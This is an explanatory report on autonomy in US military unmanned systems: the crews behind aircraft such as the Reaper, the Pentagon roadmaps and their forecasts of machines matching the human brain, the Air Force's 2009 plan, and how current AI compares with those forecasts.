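# Autonomy and the replacement of human operators in military plans for unmanned systems

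## What unmanned systems are and who operates them

An unmanned system is a military aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no person aboard, together with its control station, data links and crew. Armed forces use unmanned systems to watch territory, dispose of bombs, hunt for mines and strike targets. The US Department of Defense has published long-range plans for them since 2001, and the American armed services and other countries' defence ministries have written their own. Much of this planning concerns autonomy, a system's ability to choose its own actions within set limits, without an instruction for each one. Some planners set machine thinking equal to a human operator's as the end point of autonomy, while others rejected replacing operators and planned for people and machines to work together.

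The word "unmanned" applies only to the vehicle. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) replaced the older term "unmanned aerial vehicle" with "unmanned aircraft system" because the aircraft is only one component of the system. George Galdorisi, a retired US Navy captain, complains in AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy* that people treat "unmanned" and "autonomous" as synonyms and so overlook the often very large human workforce.

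### The people behind one aircraft

The MQ-9 Reaper, for example, is an American surveillance and attack aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan. Its basic crew is two people at a ground control station, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet. The pilot flies the aircraft, commands the mission and releases the weapons. The sensor operator runs the cameras, infrared sensors and radar, and holds a laser on the target so that a missile or bomb can home in on it. Both are operators because they directly control the system or its sensors and weapons. A supervisor sets goals for one or more machines, watches them and steps in when needed.

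A Reaper mission normally needs two such crews. One works at an airfield near the fighting and handles take-off and landing over a line-of-sight radio link. The other works in the United States and flies the rest of the mission by satellite. Senior Airman Christian Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, describes the people who work with them. A mission intelligence coordinator completes the control team. An operations director makes sure that the squadron has enough people and that crews have trained on the weapons they carry. An analyst briefs the crew on the terrain and the armed groups in the area, and forecasters check the weather, which affects these aircraft more than it does fighters or airliners. Each patrol draws on more than 30 Air Force career fields, by Clausen's count.

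The Air Force measures this work in combat air patrols, each of which is round-the-clock coverage of one area. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) lists 14 pilots and 14 sensor operators for one patrol, counting both sites, along with ten mission coordinators, 77 maintenance staff, a 30-person crew for the video and 12 specialists in intercepted signals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the total at about 170 people for a patrol by Reapers or the smaller Predators, and about 260 for the high-altitude Global Hawk, of whom about 160 are imagery analysts. On these figures, software that did all of a Reaper's flying would take over the work of 14 of the 170 people.

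### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, an operator sends each command and the machine carries it out. Galdorisi reports that most of the Navy's unmanned craft still work this way, with a controller engaged the whole time.

The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system follows rules that permit no deviation, while an autonomous system can put together different courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal. A patrol boat that steers through waypoints loaded before launch is automated, so it cannot choose another route if a fishing fleet lies across its path.

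In 2025 the US Joint Staff organised a demonstration in which three unmanned boats patrolled with cameras, infrared sensors and radar. When one recognised a simulated threat vessel, it alerted the others over a radio network, and the boats accelerated into formation and overtook the target with nobody steering. It is hard to judge how much autonomy the boats had, because Galdorisi, who describes the event, does not explain what they would have done if the target had behaved strangely. A fixed routine triggered by recognising the target would have looked much the same to an observer.

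Autonomy also belongs to particular functions more than to whole machines. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) describes four levels of autonomy (the 2002 and 2005 roadmaps used a ten-step scale). At the first level, a human makes every decision. At the second, the machine performs functions that a human has switched on, such as engine control. At the third, it starts its own actions within a task a human has given it, and at the fourth, it turns a human's goals into tasks. One aircraft can operate at several levels at once, such as when it holds its altitude at the second level while a human makes every decision to fire, which is the first level.

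### One strike, in, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a human's place in a decision, usually the decision to attack. Suppose a Reaper's camera shows a truck with a rocket launcher on its bed.

With a human in the loop, the sensor operator keeps the camera on the truck while analysts elsewhere study the same video and pass on what they notice. The crew consult commanders and lawyers about whether they may attack. Then the sensor operator points the laser at the truck, the pilot releases a missile, and the laser stays on the truck until impact. Software may help at any step, such as by flagging the truck or steadying the aircraft, but the attack cannot go ahead until a person approves it. American policy includes in this category weapons that "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" chosen by a human operator, according to the Congressional Research Service's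 *Defense Primer* (2020), a briefing for the US Congress. "Fire and forget" missiles also count because a person picks the target, even though nobody steers them after launch.

Under the definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a human is on the loop when the software recognises the truck, selects it and begins the attack, while an operator can watch and halt it. If the operator does nothing, the attack continues. The safeguard depends on how good the picture on the screen is and how many seconds the operator has to act on it. The Department of Defense noted in 2011 that the United States had for decades run defensive systems with a supervised mode of this kind on crewed ships and at bases.

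When the operator is out of the loop, someone launches the aircraft with a description of what to attack and where, then takes no further part. The aircraft finds the target and fires. Under American policy, such a machine is an autonomous weapon system, one that "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense stated in its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2017-2042* that it had no weapon able to search for, identify, track, select and engage targets independently of an operator. With such a weapon, people would still write the target description, choose the area and order the launch.

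### What a roadmap is

The Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian-led staff at the top of the Pentagon, issues the American roadmaps. In the early years, a task force for unmanned aircraft wrote them. Its deputy head, Dyke Weatherington, told AFCEA's magazine *Signal* in 2005 that the roadmap was the group's key responsibility. Each edition covers about the next 25 years. The Department of Defense chose that span in 2005 because a generation of aircraft technology takes roughly that long to go from laboratory project to fielded system.

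A roadmap has little authority of its own. The 2005 planners stated that theirs did not authorise particular systems or rank requirements, because those powers lay with the armed services and a joint council that reviews their requests. The Department of Defense called the result "a descriptive, not a prescriptive, future". The 2011 edition begins with stories set in the 2030s, including one in which an undersea robot tethers itself to a hostile submarine, and the planners warn that these stories are not requirements. A roadmap does not provide funding either. The 2017–2042 edition lists about $4.2 billion that the department requested for unmanned systems in fiscal year 2017, but only Congress could grant it. Roadmaps have influence because companies and laboratories read them to learn what the department may want to buy, and because they promote common technical standards.

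The Department of Defense has published eight editions of its roadmap for unmanned systems, in 2001 (covering 2000–2025), 2002 (2002–2027), 2005 (2005–2030), 2007 (2007–2032), 2009 (2009–2034), 2011 (2011–2036), 2013 (2013–2038) and 2018 (2017–2042). The 2007 edition, *Unmanned Systems Roadmap*, was the first to bring aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels into one plan. The services also kept writing their own plans, and by 2011 the Air Force, Army, Navy and Marine Corps each had at least one. The 2018 edition has about 60 pages, compared with 160 in the previous one. C4ISRNET's *New military drone roadmap ambivalent on killer robots* (2018) described it as less concerned with imagining future robots than with managing the ones already in service.

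The Department of Defense still makes far-reaching forecasts, and they are not all consistent. In one document, it named human-machine collaboration as "the ultimate objective" but also expected that machines would eventually have "human-like intelligence, both in terms of learning and decision making". Nobody had to reconcile the two statements, because neither required anyone to build anything.

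### Four reasons for removing operators

Planners give four main reasons for reducing or removing the operator's role: too few people, data links that fail, slow human reactions and danger to crews. They often list these together, as if one technology would solve all four problems.

The most mundane reason for autonomy is a shortage of people. In 2011 the Air Force was building up to 65 combat air patrols and calculated that it needed 1,750 pilots to sustain them. General Norton Schwartz, then its chief of staff, warned that the trend "cannot continue indefinitely". GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found the Air Force still short of pilots, sensor operators and the instructors who train both. On warships, the limit is space for operators. Two kinds of software can help, and neither has to choose targets. The first lets one supervisor run several vehicles. Engineers use the term fan-out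 for the number of vehicles one person can control before performance falls below an acceptable level. The second screens video, and would help at least as much because so many people watch it. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained in 2010 about analysts who stare at "Death TV for hours on end".

An enemy can jam a data link, distance can delay it, and rock or seawater can block it altogether. When the link fails, the machine must do whatever its operator would have done until the link returns. It is fairly easy to specify in advance how an aircraft should fly home, but not how it should finish an attack. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives operations with degraded or blocked communications as the expected use of lethal autonomous weapons. Without a link, an on-the-loop supervisor also cannot veto what the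 machine does. If the link is only weak, an aircraft can use much less bandwidth by sorting its own pictures and transmitting only the important ones, since video takes roughly ten times the bandwidth of the control signals.

Some decisions must be made faster than a person can make them, even over a good connection. The Department of Defense cited missile defence as an example, and the Defense Science Board cited cyber and electronic warfare. In these cases the machine must solve a narrow problem quickly, but it does not need a broad understanding of the war. People can stay nearby and set the conditions under which it may fire. However, the speed also undermines their supervision, because someone who cannot approve a shot in time will often be too slow to stop it.

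Danger is the oldest of the four reasons, but it is mostly a reason to take people out of the vehicle, which remote control already does. The Department of Defense used historical examples to make the case in 2005. One American reconnaissance group lost a quarter of its pilots in North Africa in the Second World War, compared with 5 percent of bomber crews over Germany. After the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane in 1960 and captured its pilot, crewed flights over Soviet territory stopped, whereas the loss of seven unmanned aircraft over China between 1965 and 1971 drew almost no attention. In 1948, however, the Air Force judged the risk of sampling nuclear clouds "manageable" and replaced its unmanned aircraft with pilots in 60-pound lead suits, some of whom later died in crashes or from radiation. None of these cases required autonomy. Danger becomes an argument for autonomy when it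 coincides with one of the other reasons, especially where the defences that would kill a crew can also jam the link to the operator.

### Which task, how well, and who answers

"Replacing the operator" can mean having a machine steer, watch video, choose a target or command a mission. These are separate jobs, and a machine's success at one is weak evidence that it can do the others, so it helps to identify first which job it would take over.

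The standard a machine has to meet depends on the task. For avoiding collisions in the air, the 2005 planners wanted "an equivalent level of safety to comparable manned systems", which testers can try to measure. Matching a human would be useless against incoming missiles, because humans react too slowly. The standard is hardest to state for situations nobody foresaw. The Department of Defense warned in 2011 that algorithms excellent at the problems they were written for "may fail, and fail badly" on others, because they lack a person's ability to step back and reconsider. Doubts remain about newer software, and the Congressional Research Service quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as calling today's frontier systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

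Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. The Department of Defense insisted in its 2018 roadmap on preserving human authority and accountability because, it said, AI could not yet reason ethically across the range of situations that forces meet. A standing directive also requires human judgment over the use of force. Some philosophers suspect that nobody could fairly be blamed for a killing that a machine chose, a problem they call the responsibility gap. Better performance would make such cases rarer but would not settle who is to blame in those that remain. The Defense Science Board wants autonomous systems to keep a permanent record of the reasoning behind their actions. This could help investigators establish what the machine did, but they would still have to decide whether the commander, the supervisor or the manufacturer should have prevented it.

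## The Pentagon roadmaps of 2002 and 2005 and the forecast of human-level machines

In August 2005 the Department of Defense wrote that it expected unmanned aircraft to develop from remotely operated robots into independent ones. It held that "ultimate autonomy", with no operator at all, would require onboard computers with abilities like those of the human brain. Such a computer would have to match the brain in speed, memory and the quality of its algorithms, which the department also called thinking patterns. The department estimated that microprocessors would equal the brain's speed around 2015, and it cited others' estimate that a personal computer would match the brain's memory closer to 2030.

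The roadmaps gave no date for the algorithms, conceding that nobody knew how much software would amount to thinking or when anyone would write it. They also conceded that programs were generally worse than people at recognising patterns. A computer as fast as a brain would therefore be of little use as a sensor operator, because most of that job is recognising patterns, such as telling a rocket launcher from a load of pipes.

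In the chapter on processors, the planners wrote that if the aim was to replace a pilot with a "mechanical facsimile", the machine would need thinking speed and memory at least equal to the pilot's, along with the responses a pilot gains from training and experience. They estimated human thinking speed at 100 trillion instructions per second (100 million MIPS) and human memory at 100 million megabytes. A supercomputer that fast cost far more than a trained person, but they expected a processor of the same speed to cost about $10,000 by 2030.

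The 2005 roadmap has one sentence on experience. The equivalent of Top Gun, the Navy's school for fighter pilots, would be "a post-flight download in seconds" for J-UCAS, a planned unmanned combat aircraft. The planners were right that once one aircraft's software can do something, every other aircraft can have the same software almost at once, whereas each new Predator pilot in 2005 needed a 13-week course with 38 hours of flying. But the planners did not explain how the first aircraft would acquire the skill.

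The press repeated the forecast without toning it down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005) predicted, in some cases, "near-sentient robots", and printed the Pentagon's timetable for supplementing or replacing crewed aircraft. Unmanned aircraft would attack air defences by 2010 and refuel other aircraft by 2020. They would take over the air combat missions of the F-15 and F-16 by 2025, and those of the newer F-22 and the big transport aircraft by 2030. At the end of 2026, pilots still fly all of these types. Another article, *Unmanned Future Plotted* (2005), listed a computer with human-equivalent speed and memory, small enough to fly, among the products expected in 2025–30, alongside a camera that records a thousand bands of colour.

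The planners also considered linking some operators more closely to their aircraft instead of replacing them. For aircraft that stayed under human control, they imagined vests that would let pilots feel turbulence and, eventually, pilots steering the aircraft directly with their nerve signals.

### The goal in other editions

Using the human brain as a measure for machines was fairly new in these plans. The processor section of the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002) forecasts faster chips and more autonomous flight but compares neither to a person. When Pentagon officials presented that edition to reporters in March 2003, they discussed investment priorities and the range of missions that unmanned aircraft could serve, according to *Pentagon Plans Heavy Investment in UAV Development* (2003).

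In 2007, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* dropped the "if" and stated that "the ultimate goal is to replace the operators". The earlier text mentioned only a pilot, while the new one also covered ground vehicles and vessels. It still required the machine to have responses "gained from training and experience". But elsewhere in the roadmap, the planners wrote that even highly autonomous systems need people to set objectives and rules of engagement, interpret what the sensors show, diagnose faults and authorise weapons. They called this a modification of the human role "rather than an elimination". The sentence about replacement is in a short paragraph on processors, and the one about people is in a section on designing controls, so it is quite possible that different specialists wrote them and no one compared the two.

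The 2007 planners were also more specific about what machines could not do. They expected visual recognition in natural conditions to be at least a decade away, and they judged that learning from past experience was still at an early stage. They wrote that if an aircraft interpreted its own pictures to save bandwidth, the rules of engagement would have to change so that commanders trusted its text report instead of its video. This would weaken the safeguard of a human in the loop, because a commander who read "truck with rocket launcher" and approved the shot would be judging the machine's report without having seen the truck.

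The target no longer appears in the main chapters of the Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009), which calls for "appropriate levels of autonomy" that the forces would choose for each machine. Its goals still include machines that handle tactics with much less intervention and a single controller who monitors several of them. However, it forecasts that the decision to fire will stay under the full control of a human operator for a significant period.

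They also noticed a problem that the earlier editions had missed. Autonomous machines would reduce the number of junior combat jobs, but the forces would still need middle-ranking and senior leaders who know the tactics well enough to direct the machines. Those leaders have always started out in junior combat jobs, so replacing only beginners with machines can still leave a force short of experts some years later.

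### The ten autonomous control levels

The roadmaps of 2002 and 2005 used brain parity to measure the computer and ten autonomous control levels to measure the aircraft's behaviour. The Office of the Secretary of Defense traced the levels to 2000, when researchers in an initiative on fixed-wing aircraft needed a way to measure autonomy. The directors of the services' research laboratories later adopted them.

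The first four levels concern a single aircraft. At level 1 a person guides it remotely. At level 2 it monitors its own condition and diagnoses faults as they occur, at level 3 it adapts to failures and changing flight conditions, and at level 4 it can plan a new route on board. The other six levels concern groups of aircraft. They coordinate at level 5, revise the group's tactics at level 6, and pursue tactical goals together at level 7. At level 8 control is distributed among them, at level 9 the group has strategic goals, and at level 10 it is a fully autonomous swarm.

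In 2005 the planners placed Predator at about level 2 and Global Hawk slightly higher. Global Hawk could fly a whole programmed mission with nobody steering, but its rating was still among the levels for single aircraft. The goal for J-UCAS was well up among the levels for groups of aircraft.

The scale is a reasonable guide to how much an aircraft does without instructions, but a poor guide to how well it does it. An aircraft flying alone could not rise above level 4 no matter how well it chose its targets, while a mediocre swarm could in principle reach level 10. None of the ten levels corresponds to recognising a target or recognising a plan that no longer makes sense. An engineer could therefore reach the top of the scale without building the brain-like computer that the same planners thought ultimate autonomy required.

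The Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme (J-UCAS) would have tested the middle of the scale. The Air Force, the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, intended its aircraft to attack air defences, strike other targets, jam enemy electronics and gather intelligence. Boeing's prototype, the X-45A, first flew in 2002. In a test in February 2005, two X-45As flew together, and when a simulated threat appeared, their software worked out which was better placed to attack it. A human operator then authorised the simulated strike.

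A year later the Pentagon ended the joint programme, J-UCAS, in its main policy review, the Quadrennial Defense Review of 2006. The Air Force turned to a new long-range bomber. The Navy kept a smaller demonstration, and its X-47B landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and refuelled in flight in 2015. The Navy then decided to buy an unmanned tanker, the MQ-25, instead of an unmanned attack aircraft. Congress had set a goal in 2000 that a third of the aircraft for striking deep in enemy territory should be unmanned by 2010, and without J-UCAS the Pentagon had no realistic way to meet it. The programme seems to have ended because of the services' priorities, since no test had shown that the software could not do the job.

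### Robots as the norm by 2025

Another official forecast came from US Joint Forces Command, which ran experiments for all the armed services until the Pentagon closed it in 2011. Its 2003 study, *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, suggested that autonomous, networked robots might be the norm on the battlefield by 2025. The study called these machines tactical autonomous combatants, a term that covered supply vehicles and scouts as well as armed robots.

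Despite the title, the team's leader, Gordon Johnson, denied that the machines would replace people. According to AFCEA's *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, he compared them to the first tanks, which many officers saw as substitutes for horses. Armies got full value from tanks only after working out new ways to fight. Johnson envisioned people assigning broad missions to the robots, which would cooperate and make decisions within preprogrammed rules of engagement. People would remain in the network and see what the robots saw. In this report's terms, they would be supervisors, though they might have little say in a particular attack.

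He argued for robots mainly because of their endurance and their ability to keep fighting despite losses. Robots do not tire, take cover under artillery fire or stop to carry a wounded comrade away. Planners commonly treat a human force as ineffective once it has lost 35 percent of its strength, whereas robots would fight until the last one was destroyed. He set three conditions for using them: they must serve national security at least as well as people do, keep soldiers out of danger and save money. Even an intelligent robot would fail the second condition if soldiers had to repair it under fire.

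Johnson argued, for example, that existing technology could locate the source of a gunshot in a city to within a metre and return fire in a fraction of a second, killing the person who had fired. Acoustics and geometry are enough to locate the shot, but whether to shoot back depends on who is there, which might be a soldier from the robot's own side or a sniper with a family in the next room. A human's slower reaction leaves time to find that out. The team left out such considerations and named long-lasting power as the hardest technical problem, ahead of any question of judgment.

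The forecast for 2025 has not come true in the form Johnson described. Unmanned machines have become common in war, but most still depend on human operators. In May 2026, Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* reported that uncrewed weapons still require a lot of people. DARPA was asking companies for ways to let a few operators direct far more robots.

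### The Air Force's objection

Some Air Force leaders doubted in 2005 that removing the pilot was worthwhile, even if the technology worked. Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, a senior Air Force purchasing officer, told a seminar that if an aircraft was big enough to hold a man, the service had concluded from its analysis that it should "go ahead and put a man in it". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he denied that this came from pilots' pride. An unmanned aircraft needs no ejection seat or cockpit displays, but it does need secure communications so that only its owner can control it, especially when it is armed. He said the costs were about equal in the near term.

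In 2002 the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that leaving out the systems that support a crew could cut an aircraft's weight by 3,000 to 5,000 pounds, and that each pound cut saved about $1,500, for a total of $4.5 million to $7.5 million per aircraft. By comparison, a Global Hawk without its sensors cost $40 million to $50 million in 2005. An expensive data link could use up much of the saving.

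Hoffman was comparing purchase prices, but the planners had a better argument about running costs. Crewed combat aircraft spent more than 95 percent of their flying time on peacetime training. The crews of unmanned aircraft could do most of their training in simulators while the aircraft stayed in storage, in one design for ten years or more. This saving was limited because unmanned aircraft would still have to fly so that the pilots of crewed aircraft could practise alongside them.

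Greater autonomy would weaken Hoffman's objection by reducing the communications an aircraft needs, though an armed aircraft would still need a link for as long as a person had to approve its attacks. The objection is also weak for small drones, which could never hold a pilot. General John Jumper, the Air Force's chief of staff, was concerned instead with how well a machine could fight. He was reluctant to hand air-to-air combat to one until it could do the job at least as well as "the greatest trained pilots in the world", but he saw no obstacle if it could. Software pilots have since flown practice dogfights against people.

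### Clock speeds stopped rising and computing power did not

The forecasts of 2002 and 2005 both relied on Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The 2002 planners gave the interval as 12 to 18 months and assumed that clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, would double every 18 months. The fastest personal computers then ran at about 3 gigahertz (GHz), or 3 billion cycles a second. Reaching 1 terahertz (1,000 GHz) required a roughly 333-fold increase, or 8.4 doublings. At 18 months each, these would take 12.6 years, until about 2015. The planners expected terahertz processors between 2015 and 2020.

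In fact the fastest desktop processors today reach about 6 GHz. They have managed one doubling in more than twenty years.

Clock speeds stalled because of heat. The power that a chip consumes rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For decades manufacturers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so chips could run faster without getting much hotter. By about 2004 transistors were so small that they leaked current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage made the leakage worse. Raising the clock speed further would have produced more heat than a computer could cheaply remove. Intel abandoned its plan for a 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, a year before the Pentagon published its forecast of when computers would match the human brain.

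Transistors, however, kept shrinking. The 2002 planners had expected them to reach a physical limit of 0.1 micron between 2015 and 2020, after which the industry would need optical, molecular or quantum processors. Intel was already selling chips from a 0.09-micron process in 2004. The planners had thus overestimated future clock speeds and underestimated how far transistors would shrink, and the second error largely made up for the first. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put many processors on one chip and run them in parallel. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, has a clock speed under 2 GHz, lower than that of a good personal computer in 2002, but it has nearly 17,000 small arithmetic units working at once.

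This approach helps only with work that divides into many independent pieces. Drawing a video game and running a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, both divide this way. In 2005 the Department of Defense recommended leaving faster processors to the commercial market and spending its research money on algorithms and radiation-resistant circuits. Two years later the planners credited the entertainment industry with driving gains in computer speed. The 2005 advice has held up well, because modern AI chips descend from graphics cards for games.

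The 2015 date for matching the brain is also too early for a single microprocessor at the Department of Defense's own rate of growth. A fast Pentium 4 of 2003 carried out about 10,000 MIPS, so reaching the target of 100 million MIPS required a ten-thousandfold increase. The Department equated an 18-month doubling with a hundredfold increase per decade, and at that rate a single microprocessor would take 20 years, until the mid-2020s, to reach the target. The 2005 chapter on processors gives 2015 as the date for supercomputers, which were already within a factor of ten of the target. Someone seems to have carried that date over to microprocessors in the passage on autonomy.

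The planners were too cautious even about supercomputers. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 100 trillion calculations per second in 2005, though treating a calculation as an instruction is only roughly right. The price also fell sooner than they expected. In 2022 Nvidia sold a $1,600 graphics card, the RTX 4090, that did about 83 trillion calculations per second, so two of them beat the planners' figure for about a third of the $10,000 they had expected it to cost in 2030.

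### How much computing a brain does

There was no general agreement on the planners' figure for the brain, although they called it "generally agreed". It is the same figure that Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had published in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec started with the retina, which he understood better than the rest of the brain. Its circuits detect edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and he judged that a computer would need about 1,000 MIPS to do the same. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 to get 100 million MIPS. For memory, he counted one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells.

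This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina, and that a programmer could reproduce its results as efficiently. Either assumption could be wrong. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, compared several methods of estimating the requirement in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thought it more likely than not that 1,000 trillion calculations per second, ten times Moravec's figure, would be enough to do what the brain does. He saw a less than 10 percent chance that more than a million times that amount would be needed. His estimates assume that someone has the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

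The table compares these estimates with the speeds of three Nvidia chips. The Jetson models are small computers for robots and drones. The comparison overstates their performance relative to the H100, because they reach these speeds using less precise numbers.

| | Calculations per second | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Moravec and the 2005 roadmap | 100 trillion | 100,000 gigabytes | about 20 watts |
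| Human brain, Carlsmith | 1,000 trillion | no estimate | about 20 watts |
| H100, for data centres | about 990 trillion (16-bit) | 80 gigabytes | up to 700 watts |
| Jetson Thor | about 1,000 trillion (4-bit) | 128 gigabytes | up to 130 watts |
| Jetson Orin Nano | about 33 trillion (8-bit) | 8 gigabytes | up to 25 watts |

An aircraft the size of a Reaper can carry a computer fast enough to meet both estimates. A small battery-powered drone can carry one with about a third of the speed Moravec thought necessary. Memory is much further behind, as the planners expected. Jetson Thor's working memory is nearly 800 times smaller than the roadmap's figure, although slower storage drives with that capacity exist. Power also constrains small drones. One of the DARPA requests that Defense One described is for materials that would themselves do some of the computing in robots without a cable to a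 power supply or a larger computer.

### Why fast computers did not become experienced operators

In the 1980s the Pentagon tried to build a robotic assistant for fighter crews under the Pilot's Associate programme. In 2005 the Department of Defense blamed the programme's failure on processors that were too slow. Those were certainly part of the problem, but engineers at the time mostly built such assistants by interviewing experts and writing their knowledge down as rules, and faster processors would have run the same rules more quickly but not improved them.

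Rules are expensive to program. In 2007 the Department of Defense put the cost of its most critical code at $200 a line, over half of it for quality assurance. At that rate, a program of a million lines would cost $200 million. The greater difficulty is that experts cannot state much of what they know, and more calculations per second do not supply that knowledge. A sensor operator who sees two men lifting a long tube onto a truck may suspect that it is a pipe because they lift it so easily, or because trucks from the same yard have carried pipes all week. If asked for a rule, she could give one that fits this case but fails on the next.

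Learning from data offered a way around this because engineers didn't have to write the rules themselves. They give a neural network a labelled example, compare its output with the correct label, and adjust each of the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error. After millions of examples, the network can label pictures that weren't among them, though its makers can't state the rule it follows.

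The method was old, but it needed large collections of examples and the parallel chips that the games industry had made cheap. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a network on 1.2 million photographs using two graphics cards. In a contest to name the object in a picture, their network's five best guesses missed the right answer about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors than a trained person, who got roughly 5 percent of the same pictures wrong.

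That result suggests that the planners' forecasts varied in accuracy. In 2005 they expected some unmanned aircraft to recognise target vehicles automatically by 2010, according to *Unmanned Future Plotted*, which was too early. Their 2007 estimate that visual recognition in natural conditions was at least ten years away was closer, and if anything slightly pessimistic. However, recognising objects in a contest's clear photographs is easier than recognising vehicles on a battlefield, where crews may disguise them with nets or other camouflage.

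Learning also made something like the Top Gun download possible. Training a large network can take months in a data centre, but copying the result onto an aircraft takes minutes. Getting the right experience to learn from is harder. Photographs of trucks are plentiful, but there are no recordings of an enemy's new tactic until the enemy has used it. Recordings can also be hard to label. After a strike, the crew may never find out whether the men really were carrying a pipe, so neither a network nor the crew can learn from the recording what they should have seen. Simulators can supply practice where the rules are well understood, as in aerodynamics, but they are less useful for how people behave in a village that nobody has modelled.

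### What general-purpose models can do in late 2026

The networks of 2012 each learned one task, whereas today's general-purpose models learn from enormous quantities of text, images and computer code, then practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. These models have gone a long way towards meeting the requirement that the 2005 planners could not put a date on. In 2007 the planners did not expect machines to understand natural speech within the decade, and in 2009 they still listed giving a robot its mission in ordinary language as a distant aim. Current models follow long, complicated instructions in ordinary language, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

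Machines match very able people on some intellectual work. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, enough for a gold-medal score. If thinking means solving a well-defined problem at a desk, machines have reached the standard that the roadmaps set, a few years before the latest date they gave.

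It would be risky to infer from a model's success at mathematics that it could watch a road for a day and pick out the one truck that matters. An Olympiad problem states everything a contestant needs to know, and a judge can check the proof. A sensor operator gets no such statement, and much of the skill lies in noticing that there is a problem.

Flying does not require a general-purpose model, since ordinary autopilots already do it reliably. The model would be more useful for the operator's other work, such as making sense of an odd scene or changing the plan.

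For now, the strongest models run in data centres, so an aircraft could use one only over the data link that autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when each parameter is stored in four bits, and Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory. Engineers can fit smaller, less capable models on board, and an aircraft would have to rely on one of these if an enemy jammed its link and cut it off from its operator.

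## The US Air Force plan of 2009 and the crews of Predator and Reaper

By 2009 the US Air Force could buy unmanned aircraft faster than it could train people to fly them. It responded with a plan reaching to 2047, the service's hundredth year, in which one person would first fly several aircraft at once and later direct swarms. Michael Donley, the secretary of the Air Force, and General Schwartz approved the plan on 23 June, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) started from the jobs that people did around the aircraft, rather than from a comparison of computers with a pilot's brain, as the Pentagon's roadmaps had done.

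The planners listed ten assumptions. Some were minor, such as the assumption that standard interfaces would make equipment cheaper to upgrade. The plan depended mainly on others. The planners assumed that unmanned aircraft are most useful where the human body limits a mission, for instance through fatigue or slow reactions, and that robust, redundant communications would let people supervise aircraft instead of flying them. They also assumed that industry would deliver the technology in time and that the Air Force could afford it.

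### From one aircraft per pilot to a swarm

The plan has four stages. In the first, in 2009 and 2010, the Air Force would improve multi-aircraft control, a ground station from which one pilot and four sensor operators could run up to four aircraft. The Air Force intended the station for "benign" operations, chiefly the flight between the airfield and the patrol area. That flight can take several hours a day for each aircraft, and under the existing system a pilot had to be present throughout. The planners expected to need up to 40 percent fewer operators for transit.

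The second stage, to 2015, concerned purchasing. Manufacturers owned the software in their aircraft, so nobody else could easily improve it, and the Air Force wanted common standards that would let rival companies supply better parts. In the third stage, from 2015 to 2025, unmanned aircraft would join civil air traffic and fly in formation with crewed ones, sometimes as a "loyal wingman" carrying extra weapons for a human pilot. Software would also sort the video, most of which the Air Force used once and never analysed again.

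The plan's last stage runs from 2025 to 2047. One pilot would command a swarm of aircraft that found and attacked targets, while machines on the ground refuelled and repaired them. The Air Force expected its spending on people to move from operations and maintenance to design. Each aircraft would get new tactics from programmers or from what others in the swarm had learned, much like the instant Top Gun download that the Pentagon had imagined in 2005. By the plan's schedule this stage has already begun, but the Pentagon is still funding basic research on how swarms should organise themselves.

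### On the loop, if the law allows

The planners predicted that people would increasingly move from being in the loop to being on it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions", because they thought that by 2047 a machine could observe a situation, decide and act within microseconds or even nanoseconds. They also wanted the supervisor to be able to override the system instantaneously. But a person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal, and a machine that takes a microsecond over each decision would make 200,000 decisions in that time. The crews of Patriot missile batteries made fatal mistakes in 2003 even though they had far more time than that.

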